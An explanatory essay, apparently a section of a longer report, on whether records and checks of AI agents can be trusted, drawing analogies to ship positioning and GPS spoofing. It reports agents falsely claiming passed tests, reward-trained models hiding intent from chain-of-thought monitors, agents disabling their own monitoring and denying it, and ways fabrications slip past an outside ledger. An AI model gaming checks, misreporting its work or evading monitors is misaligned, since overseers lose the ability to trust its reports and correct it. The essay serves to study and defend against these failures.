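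### Sixteen frameworks and 28 falsified records

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated whether someone who wasn't present at a run can check the record the harness left. They first examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three kept an append-only log, but the harness wrote it, and one of those added a checksum that the harness also computed. The other thirteen kept no such log.

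A language model examined the projects and had to quote the relevant files and lines. A model from another company repeated the examination and also found no such record. Human annotators checked some of the other properties in the audit but not this one. The sample excludes products whose source code isn't public, such as Claude Code. Four of the 16 projects had almost no activity in the previous year.

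The researchers then tested what a hash chain would detect. They added one to the record of a coding harness called Aider and altered the harness to write false records during the run. In 14 runs, it left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a statement that all the tests had passed, which the model had never made. All 28 records passed the hash chain's verification because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

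Harnesses that nobody has tampered with also leave things out of their records. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%) were missing from the records. Most were missing for this reason, and most of the rest because the harness had rejected an argument. The gaps affected 19 of the runs, and nothing in the records indicated them.

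Of the 365 unaltered records that the researchers compared with an outside log, 33 would have misled a reader. Nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent, so the proportion isn't a general error rate for harnesses. But a reader who has only the record can't tell whether it is misleading.

### What readers notice

A careful reader might still notice that something is wrong with a record. Dai and colleagues tested this by running five harnesses twice on each of 14 programming tasks, for a total of 140 runs. They gave the records to three language models and asked them to identify what the agent did, what fault it was dealing with and whether anyone had altered the record.

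The records were useful for understanding the runs. The models identified the fault in 74% to 91% of the runs when they had the record and two pieces of outside evidence, the failing test's output from before the run and the list of code changes after it. When they had only the final code, they identified the fault in at most 17% of the runs.

The readers did much worse at finding alterations. The researchers copied 115 records and changed one item in each copy by removing a message, rewriting one (for example, turning a failed test into a passed one), or adding a fake one. They refined their method until Claude Sonnet 5, one of the three readers, could no longer reliably pick out the altered copy when it saw both versions side by side, so these results apply to fairly careful alterations.

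| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human annotators, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, mainly because it called so many records altered. It flagged altered records at a rate about 44 percentage points higher than unaltered ones, the same gap as Claude's. If half of all records had been altered, a record that Claude passed would still have a 35% chance of having been altered.

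Missing messages were especially hard to notice. Claude and DeepSeek also read the records from the runs in which Aider wrote falsely. When asked whether each record was faithful, DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 records with missing messages unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 honest ones. Claude called 7 of 14 and 5 of 13 unfaithful, respectively. DeepSeek couldn't distinguish records with the invented test result from honest ones either, calling 11 of 14 unfaithful in both groups. Claude flagged the invented result in all 14 records, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's report every time. Readers therefore have to be asked about the record itself, and even then they may not notice missing messages.

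The models also overestimated their evidence. They had to quote the passages behind their answers and label which quotations rested on more than the agent's own words. Claude gave 87% of its quotations that label, but only 69% qualified under a mechanical rule. The figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. The rule was generous, since it accepted any tool output that the harness had filed. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material written outside the harness. Human annotators agreed with the rule on 82 of the 100 quotations they judged.

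### A ledger outside the harness

A harness has to communicate with the model, and it has to start programs and change files to get anything done. Dai and colleagues placed recorders at both of these points, outside the harness. One recorder logged every request to the model and every reply, and the other logged every process that started and every file that changed. The two logs formed a ledger that the harness couldn't write to or change.

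The researchers compared the ledger with the harness's record, much as Vispute and Kadam do with their interceptors' logs, but they also measured how often the comparison succeeded. One check looks for entries that appear only in the ledger, which indicate omissions, and a reverse check looks for entries that appear only in the record, which indicate fabrications or rewrites. Both checks use simple text matching, and no model judges whether the account is plausible.

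The two checks found every omission and fabrication in the 28 records that Aider falsified. The harder tests used records from new runs, and an auditor would read these records one at a time without seeing an unaltered copy.

| Records | Alterations found | Unaltered records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with DeepSeek V4, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand, 1 with all exemptions |
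| Runs with GPT-5.5, three harnesses, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The other two harnesses with GPT-5.5, added later under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The omission check flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records in the second row. These findings were correct, because SWE-agent had dropped the tool calls.

A check that never raises a false alarm might be too lenient. To rule this out, the researchers compared unaltered records with ledgers from other tasks, and the reverse check flagged all 199 comparisons. With only 84 records, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%.

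Giving the ledger to the readers instead of comparing it mechanically helped little. On the 140 original runs, it changed how often the models identified the fault by at most about two percentage points. The researchers didn't test whether readers could find alterations using the ledger.

### Exemptions as a zero point

The 37 false alarms in the first row of the table show how a check's zero point can depend on the system being checked. Harnesses legitimately record some things that never pass between them and the model. For example, the output of a run's last tool call never goes back to the model, because the run is over. The reverse check flags this output because it is in the record but not in the ledger. The researchers therefore needed to exempt normal differences like this one from the check.

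The researchers named some of these exemptions before they read the records and added others afterwards. Most of the 37 alarms involved the last tool output, which they had first exempted for one harness and later for two more. The final figure of one false alarm therefore partly reflects adjusting the check to the records it was supposed to test. This resembles recalibrating a position reference to the controller's estimate, although the researchers had a good reason for each exemption and reported both figures. The result of 0 in 84 is much stronger evidence, because they settled every exemption before those records existed.

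Each exemption also creates a place where the check can't find a false entry. In the 84 runs, the check missed one rewrite, which changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a run's last tool output. The exemption for last tool outputs had removed false alarms, but it also caused the check to miss this false entry.

Using a harness's normal behaviour as a baseline carries the same risk. When the researchers compared altered records with their originals, the omission check ignored anything missing from both. Ignoring these gaps is sensible when measuring whether the check finds a deliberate change. But if an auditor treated everything SWE-agent usually leaves out as normal, its dropped tool calls could become part of the baseline. The researchers found the dropped calls by running the check on untouched records.

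### When the harness also misled the model

A ledger of model traffic has its own weakness, because the harness supplies much of the ledger's data. If the harness gives the model a false test result and writes the same result in its own record, the ledger will also contain it, and the two records will match.

Dai and colleagues tested this with another harness, mini-SWE-agent. They inserted code that, whenever the task's test failed, replaced the output with a message that the test had passed, before the output reached the model or the record. The code also changed the exit code to indicate success. An exit code is a number that a program returns to the operating system when it ends, normally zero for success and another number if a test fails.

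A test failed in 11 of 14 runs, giving the inserted code a result to falsify. In those runs, the harness's record and the log of model traffic contained the same false result. The other part of the ledger took the exit code from the operating system before the inserted code could change it. Comparing the two exit codes revealed the false result in all 11 runs and raised no alarm in 14 ordinary runs.

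The false results did less damage than the researchers had expected. The agent still fixed the fault in 12 of the 14 runs, although every test result it saw was a pass. When Claude had only the harness's record of the other two runs, it correctly reported that the fault remained. When it also had the ledger, it wrongly reported that the agent had fixed the fault. Two runs are weak evidence, but the ledger may have misled Claude because part of it repeated the harness's false results. DeepSeek was wrong about both runs with or without the ledger.

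The experiment closely parallels IMO's requirement for position references that work on different principles. The harness's record and the log of model traffic were like two satellite receivers that depend on one correction signal. Both contained copies of text that had passed through the harness, so a third copy would have been no better as a check. The exit code, which recorded how a program had ended, reached the ledger by a route the harness didn't control.

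Even so, the exit code is useful evidence only if the test is sound. If a harness replaced the test with one that always passes, the program really would return zero. The ledger would show that a file had changed, but comparing exit codes wouldn't reveal the replacement. Similarly, a ship's taut wire would still measure its angle correctly if someone moved the seabed weight.

### What the ledger cannot see

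The ledger shows that a model made a statement but not whether it was true. If the model wrongly claims to have checked a file, the claim will appear in both the ledger and the record, and neither check will detect the error. The process log might show that no program opened the file, but an auditor would have to look for that separately. Like Vispute and Kadam's interceptors, the ledger also can't show whether a remote system did what it reported doing.

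The reverse check also excludes the prompts that a harness writes, because no independent recorder can confirm where they came from. For the last tool output, the ledger has only the exit code of the program that produced it. If the program ended normally but the harness changed a number in its output, the exit code would still be correct and wouldn't reveal the change.

The researchers also gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and had it make 100 attempts to get fabrications past the reverse check. The 65 attempts with new text all failed, but the 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record all succeeded, because the check tested only whether the sentence had ever passed between the harness and the model. A stricter rule, which the researchers wrote after the first 50 attempts, caught all of the second 50. But it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness,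 and the original rule had flagged none of them.

Whoever runs the ledger can rewrite it. If the auditor doesn't trust the agent's operator, the model provider's records may offer a further check. For the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, the provider had stored copies of all 708 calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. Those matched too, but the operator's ledger was the only outside record of the other 158.

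The ledger's overhead is low enough for ordinary use. It delayed each model call by about a millisecond. The data it must store is only slightly larger than the harness's own record, although the researchers' version took up 2.8 times as much space. The tests covered programming tasks of at most seven minutes, with one operator and five harnesses, so longer tasks and other kinds of work may produce differences that need new exemptions.

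## When errors adapt to the check

A worn taut wire gives the same wrong readings whatever test the controller applies to them. The argument's fourth premise is that an AI system's errors also stay the same whatever the check. Every detection rate depends on this premise. For example, FaithDetector checks coding agents' reports, and its detection rate could fall sharply if developers trained agents until their reports passed its check.

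### Three sources of error

Some errors are chance faults, whose causes have nothing to do with the check. Worn wires, air bubbles and lost log files belong here.

Other errors come from outsiders who want to deceive. A person who knows how a check works can choose a false signal that will pass it.

Optimisation can also cause errors. If developers reward an AI system for passing a check, or the system searches for plans that will pass, it may arrive at behaviour that passes without doing the job. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. For example, an agent rewarded whenever the airline's database shows a reservation might learn to hold seats without paying for them.

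A check can be excellent against chance faults and useless against the other two. The Fermat test for prime numbers is a good illustration. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses it to explore whether some tampering might be impossible to recognise. To test a number n, pick a smaller number a and check whether

aⁿ divided by n leaves the remainder a

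The Fermat test checks whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime n passes for every a. The number 9 fails with a = 2, because 2⁹ = 512 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 9, not 2. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every a. Only 43 numbers below a million pass for every a without being prime, compared with 78,498 primes, so a randomly chosen number that keeps passing is almost certainly prime. But someone who wants to pass off a composite number as prime can choose 561, and repeating the test won't expose it, although dividing by 3 would.

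### A yacht that followed a false position

*Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* (Bhatti and Humphreys, 2017) describes a June 2013 experiment in the Mediterranean in which researchers, with the crew's cooperation, took control of a 65 m yacht's course by broadcasting counterfeit GPS signals. The yacht was under way and not under DP, but its crew used the reported position much as a DP controller does.

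The false signals moved the reported position slowly sideways from the planned course. The captain steered to correct this, which took the ship off course in the opposite direction. The false position moved at 0.5 m per second until the ship was 200 m off course, which takes about seven minutes, and then at 2 m per second until it was 700 m off. The captain kept the reported position within 200 m of the planned course throughout.

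A spare satellite receiver would not have helped. Bhatti and Humphreys compare the experiment with the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty near Nantucket in 1995. A loose antenna cable had made its GPS unit switch to estimating the position from the ship's compass and speed. The crew didn't notice, and the ship was 31 km off course when it hit the shoals. Afterwards, manufacturers made the loss of a satellite signal more obvious on the bridge, and spare receivers became standard. These are good defences against a loose cable, but counterfeit signals cause no apparent loss of signal and give both receivers the same false position. On a DP ship, the two receivers could outvote a correct acoustic reference.

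The experiment shows that such control is possible, but it doesn't show how common it is. Bhatti and Humphreys knew of no confirmed malicious attack of this kind when they wrote their paper, though IMCA has since warned that people spoof satellite signals in some regions.

### Why a slow drift looks like a current

A ship's crew can predict its position from the compass and the speed log, which measures speed through the water. Neither instrument detects a current, because a current carries the ship and the surrounding water together. Crews therefore work out the current from the gap between the predicted position and the satellite position. A false satellite position that moves slowly sideways produces the same gap, and the crew attributes it to a current, just as a DP filter includes a slow drift in its estimate of the current.

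Bhatti and Humphreys designed a test that compares the two positions at regular intervals and raises an alarm if the gap is too large to be natural. A longer interval makes a false drift easier to notice. Over a time t, a false drift at speed v moves the reported position by v × t. The natural gap grows only in proportion to √t once t is fairly long, because wind and current vary and their effects partly cancel. With the values in Bhatti and Humphreys' main example, the natural gap is typically about 80 m after 10 minutes and 300 m after 100 minutes, while a false drift of 0.1 m per second adds 60 m and 600 m. But if the interval is too long, a faster drift can cause damage before the next test.

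In that example, the ship becomes unsafe when it is 3 km off course, and the crew accepts one false alarm a month. For drifts between 0.1 and 1 m per second, the best interval is about 100 minutes. Even so, the most dangerous drifts have a 67% chance of taking the ship past the limit undetected:

- At 1 m per second, the drift takes 50 minutes to reach 3 km, so half the time no test falls within it.
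- At 0.1 m per second, it takes more than eight hours and faces five tests. Each test starts from the last reported position, so it sees only the latest 600 m of drift, while the alarm limit works out at roughly 1 km.

The worst drift goes undetected more than 90% of the time when the ship has 400 m of room or less, but almost never when it has 7 km.

The researchers later ran the test on the yacht's recorded data, with a 200 m limit, an interval of 250 seconds and five different starting times. None of the five series detected the slow drift before the yacht was 200 m off course. Four detected the faster drift before it reached 700 m. The yacht's speed log was broken, so the researchers assumed a speed of 15 knots.

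A crew can detect a false satellite position sooner when it can predict the ship's movement more precisely, because the normal gap between the predicted and reported positions is then smaller. Sensors that measure position over the ground help more. Near land, a crew can compare radar echoes with the coastline on the chart, but the two often match poorly even when nothing is wrong. The positions that other ships broadcast are weaker evidence, because they also come from satellites and are easy to fake.

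A DP ship with a taut wire is much better protected than the yacht was. A false drift of 0.1 m per second would open a 3 m gap between the satellite and wire readings in 30 seconds, because a false satellite signal doesn't affect the wire, which is anchored by a weight on the seabed. Bhatti and Humphreys warn that attackers could deceive radar and acoustic systems too, but keeping several false readings consistent is harder than falsifying one.

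Designing a test against a deceiver also differs from designing one against faults. For faults, Salzmann found it crucial to specify the likely errors in advance. Bhatti and Humphreys point out that the more a defender assumes about the attack, the more an attacker gains by doing something else. They looked for a combination of test and attack that neither side could improve on alone, but didn't find one. They settled for a test that makes no assumptions about the path of the false position, although it is less sensitive to any particular path than a test designed for that path.

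### The diamond in the vault

In these cases the person who falsified the sensors was an outsider. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe how an AI system might do so in the course of its own work. In their thought experiment, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It works as follows:

1. A predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show.
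2. People judge how good the predicted video looks, and a model learns to imitate their judgements.
3. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video gets the best rating.

Some of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One may keep a thief out, while another may let the thief take the diamond but make the camera keep showing it. The two videos look the same and get the same rating, so the ratings don't steer the search toward the sequence that protects the diamond.

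The predictor has to take the tampering into account to predict the second video correctly, so the information that the diamond is gone is somewhere in the system, even though it isn't in the video. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting the system to report such information "eliciting latent knowledge".

An obvious approach is to train part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions about cases that people understand, but this doesn't ensure correct answers in harder cases. A reporter that gives what the predictor has inferred about the diamond would do as well in training as one that gives what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video fools people, and nobody can supply reliable training answers for those cases. Zhao and colleagues' lemma about logs has the same structure, because the available evidence there also fits two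 possibilities equally well.

A natural response is to install more sensors, perhaps with cameras watching one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but aren't satisfied with it. It may fail against a system that can carry out sufficiently sophisticated plans, and they consider it dangerous to depend on ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

The thought experiment comes from a search for a training method that works even in the worst case, a much stricter standard than most engineering has to meet. Ship designers use the taut wire even though someone might move the weight. The thought experiment shows that a system could pass every check while failing at its task, but it gives no estimate of how likely this is.

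### Four datasets of tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets for testing this problem. In each, several measurements indicate whether an outcome occurred. In some examples, called "fake positives", all the measurements are positive but the outcome did not occur.

| Dataset | What a fake positive looks like | Result |
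|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program removes the diamond from a list, but other commands make the list look as if it still contained one | Four techniques beat the simple methods |
| Stories | An AI in a story misses its profit target but plans to mislead the auditor | The best technique beat the simple methods but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | A rewritten text has the features that the checks look for, but for a different reason | The best technique beat the simple methods but fell well short of the ceiling |
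| Program correctness | A function meant to add two numbers returns twice the first, and the only tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 | No technique clearly beat the simple methods |

Each dataset has a trusted part, in which the measurements always match the outcome, and an untrusted part, in which they may not. A detector can be trained on all the measurements but has no access to the true outcomes in the untrusted part. Its score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The ceiling is the score of a model trained on the true outcomes.

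The paper is inconsistent about the diamond dataset. According to its main text, none of the techniques came close to the ceiling, but its summary table shows four that did. On the other three datasets, a large gap clearly remained.

The technique that did best on the stories resembles comparing a ship's position references. An attempt to tamper with all three measurements sometimes alters only one or two, so they disagree. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise what is distinctive about a language model's internal activity in these cases, then applied it to cases where all the measurements agreed. The technique needs examples of such partial failures, but neither the text dataset nor the program dataset contains strong evidence of failed tampering.

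The researchers created the mismatches themselves, and no AI system changed its behaviour to avoid a detector. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model's internal activity helps reveal tampering, but not whether it would still help after the model was trained against the detector. The program dataset comes closest to an everyday problem, but its inputs include the test cases, which Roger and colleagues call very unrealistic.

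A related approach is to check why a reading is good. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the normal explanation for the diamond's appearance on camera, using cases without tampering, then checking whether it also accounts for the picture in each new case. This would expose readings that are right for the wrong reason, like those of a frozen satellite receiver on a ship that hasn't moved. The Fermat test suggests why this approach may be difficult in general. The number 561 passes for a different reason than a prime does, but the result is the same.

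Evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from models in actual use, and much of it is about what happens when a check becomes part of training.

### Training on the check's verdict

Suppose an agent attempts a very hard task 1,000 times. It succeeds 20 times and falsely reports success the other 980 times. A check passes all the real successes and catches 960 of the false reports, or 98%. The developer then rewards the 40 attempts that passed, 20 of which were false reports.

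Training makes the rewarded behaviour more common. If it strengthens both kinds equally until nothing else is left, half of the agent's reports will be false and the check will catch none of them. The check will still work as before, but the agent will no longer make the errors that the check can catch. The training would look like a complete success to the developer because every report would pass.

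The difficulty of the task matters as much as the quality of the check. If the agent had really succeeded 600 times and the check had missed 2% of the 400 false reports, only 8 of the 608 rewarded attempts (1.3%) would have been false.

Real training doesn't necessarily strengthen both kinds equally. In OpenAI's experiment with confessions, the model learned to give answers that fooled a weak judge, while its confessions became more accurate under the same judge. Training on a check can improve a system's reports if honesty is the easier way to pass, but is likely to make the check unreliable if deception is easier.

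In March 2025, OpenAI published evidence that a check can become unreliable in this way. Its reasoning models often wrote in their chains of thought that they intended to cheat on a task, and another model could effectively flag the misbehaviour by reading this reasoning. But when training applied strong supervision directly to the reasoning, models could learn to hide their intentions while continuing to misbehave. Flags would then become rarer without any improvement in behaviour.

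A small amount of such training may do little harm. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training. It found no clear evidence that this made the reasoning harder to monitor, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects enough of this grading to make monitoring less reliable, and aims to avoid it. Anthropic has made the same mistake. The reasoning of three of its models was exposed to grading in 8% of training episodes, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

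Monitoring can also become harder for other reasons. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026) quotes OpenAI as reporting a substantial decrease in how well GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought can reveal the model's behaviour. This decrease weakens one of the checks, but it doesn't show that Astra was trained against a monitor.

It also makes another measurement harder to interpret. In its documentation for Astra, OpenAI defines "oversight gaming" as acting on reasoning about grading or monitoring in a way that undermines what an evaluation result is supposed to mean. OpenAI measures such reasoning only where the model writes it down. A later model with fewer recorded cases might be gaming its evaluations less, or only writing about it less.

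### Checks that the system cannot reach or predict

The best response to these problems is to make the check more like a seabed weight. If a system can neither change a sensor nor predict what it will measure, its errors can't easily adapt to that sensor. This restores part of the DP assumption, and how much depends on what the system can access and work out, and on how people use the results.

Reach is the easiest to control. A booking agent that can use only an airline's public website can't rewrite the airline's internal records. An agent with wide access to its own company's computers may be able to tamper with the systems that check it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two agents had weakened their own monitoring and that one of them had then denied it. An operator can keep the monitor on a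 system for which the agent has no credentials. Dai and colleagues' ledger met this condition, but a model that knew the ledger's rules still got false entries past them.

Unpredictability helps even when the system knows a check exists. Bhatti and Humphreys assume that an attacker may know the interval between tests but not their exact times. In their 3 km example, an attacker who knew the times could start a fast drift just after one test, finish before the next, and never be caught. If the attacker does not know the times, a test falls within the drift half the time. Unpredictable structure likewise makes military GPS signals hard to counterfeit.

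An operator could test an agent's reports by checking a random sample of bookings without announcing which ones. The agent then can't report accurately only on the bookings that will be checked. This works only if nothing in the task, such as a test account or an unusual customer name, reveals which bookings those are.

A stronger check is to hold back a sensor and not tell the system that it exists. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* proposes comparing the data predicted for this hidden sensor with the data predicted for the ordinary ones. A system that plans only to make the ordinary sensors' readings look good has no incentive to fool the hidden one, so a mismatch would be evidence of tampering. The check could fail if the system finds every sensor.

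The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* explains how this could happen. A capable system might notice the hidden sensor directly or infer its location from what people have done in the past. Even if it weren't certain, it could plan for any sensor that might be there. New experiments after the event could also fail, because the system may have altered the instruments that record the result. If an AI system designs the experiment, the experiment itself might create the signs of tampering it was meant to find. Some tampering might leave nothing for any sensor to detect. For example, tiny machines could replace the diamond and imitate its response to almost any experiment.

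The Alignment Research Center claims only that these failures are possible and does not estimate their probability. Its example of tiny machines is no reason to distrust an airline's records of what a booking agent did last week. For present-day agents that act through ordinary software, random checks and records the agents can't alter should restore most of the protection against false reports of actions. These measures protect much less against false reports about internal states, because there is usually no outside sensor to hold back.

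People can also use up a hidden check without the system ever learning of it. Suppose a held-back check catches a badly behaved version of an agent 90% of the time. If the developer tests one bad version, it has a 10% chance of passing. If the developer discards each version that fails and trains another, and all of them are bad in different ways, the probability that at least one of 20 passes is

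1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

A developer who replaces each version that fails a check until one passes has selected for passing the check, even if no version was trained on it. When a version fails, the developer should therefore look for the cause before training a replacement, and should test the replacement with a check that wasn't used to select it.
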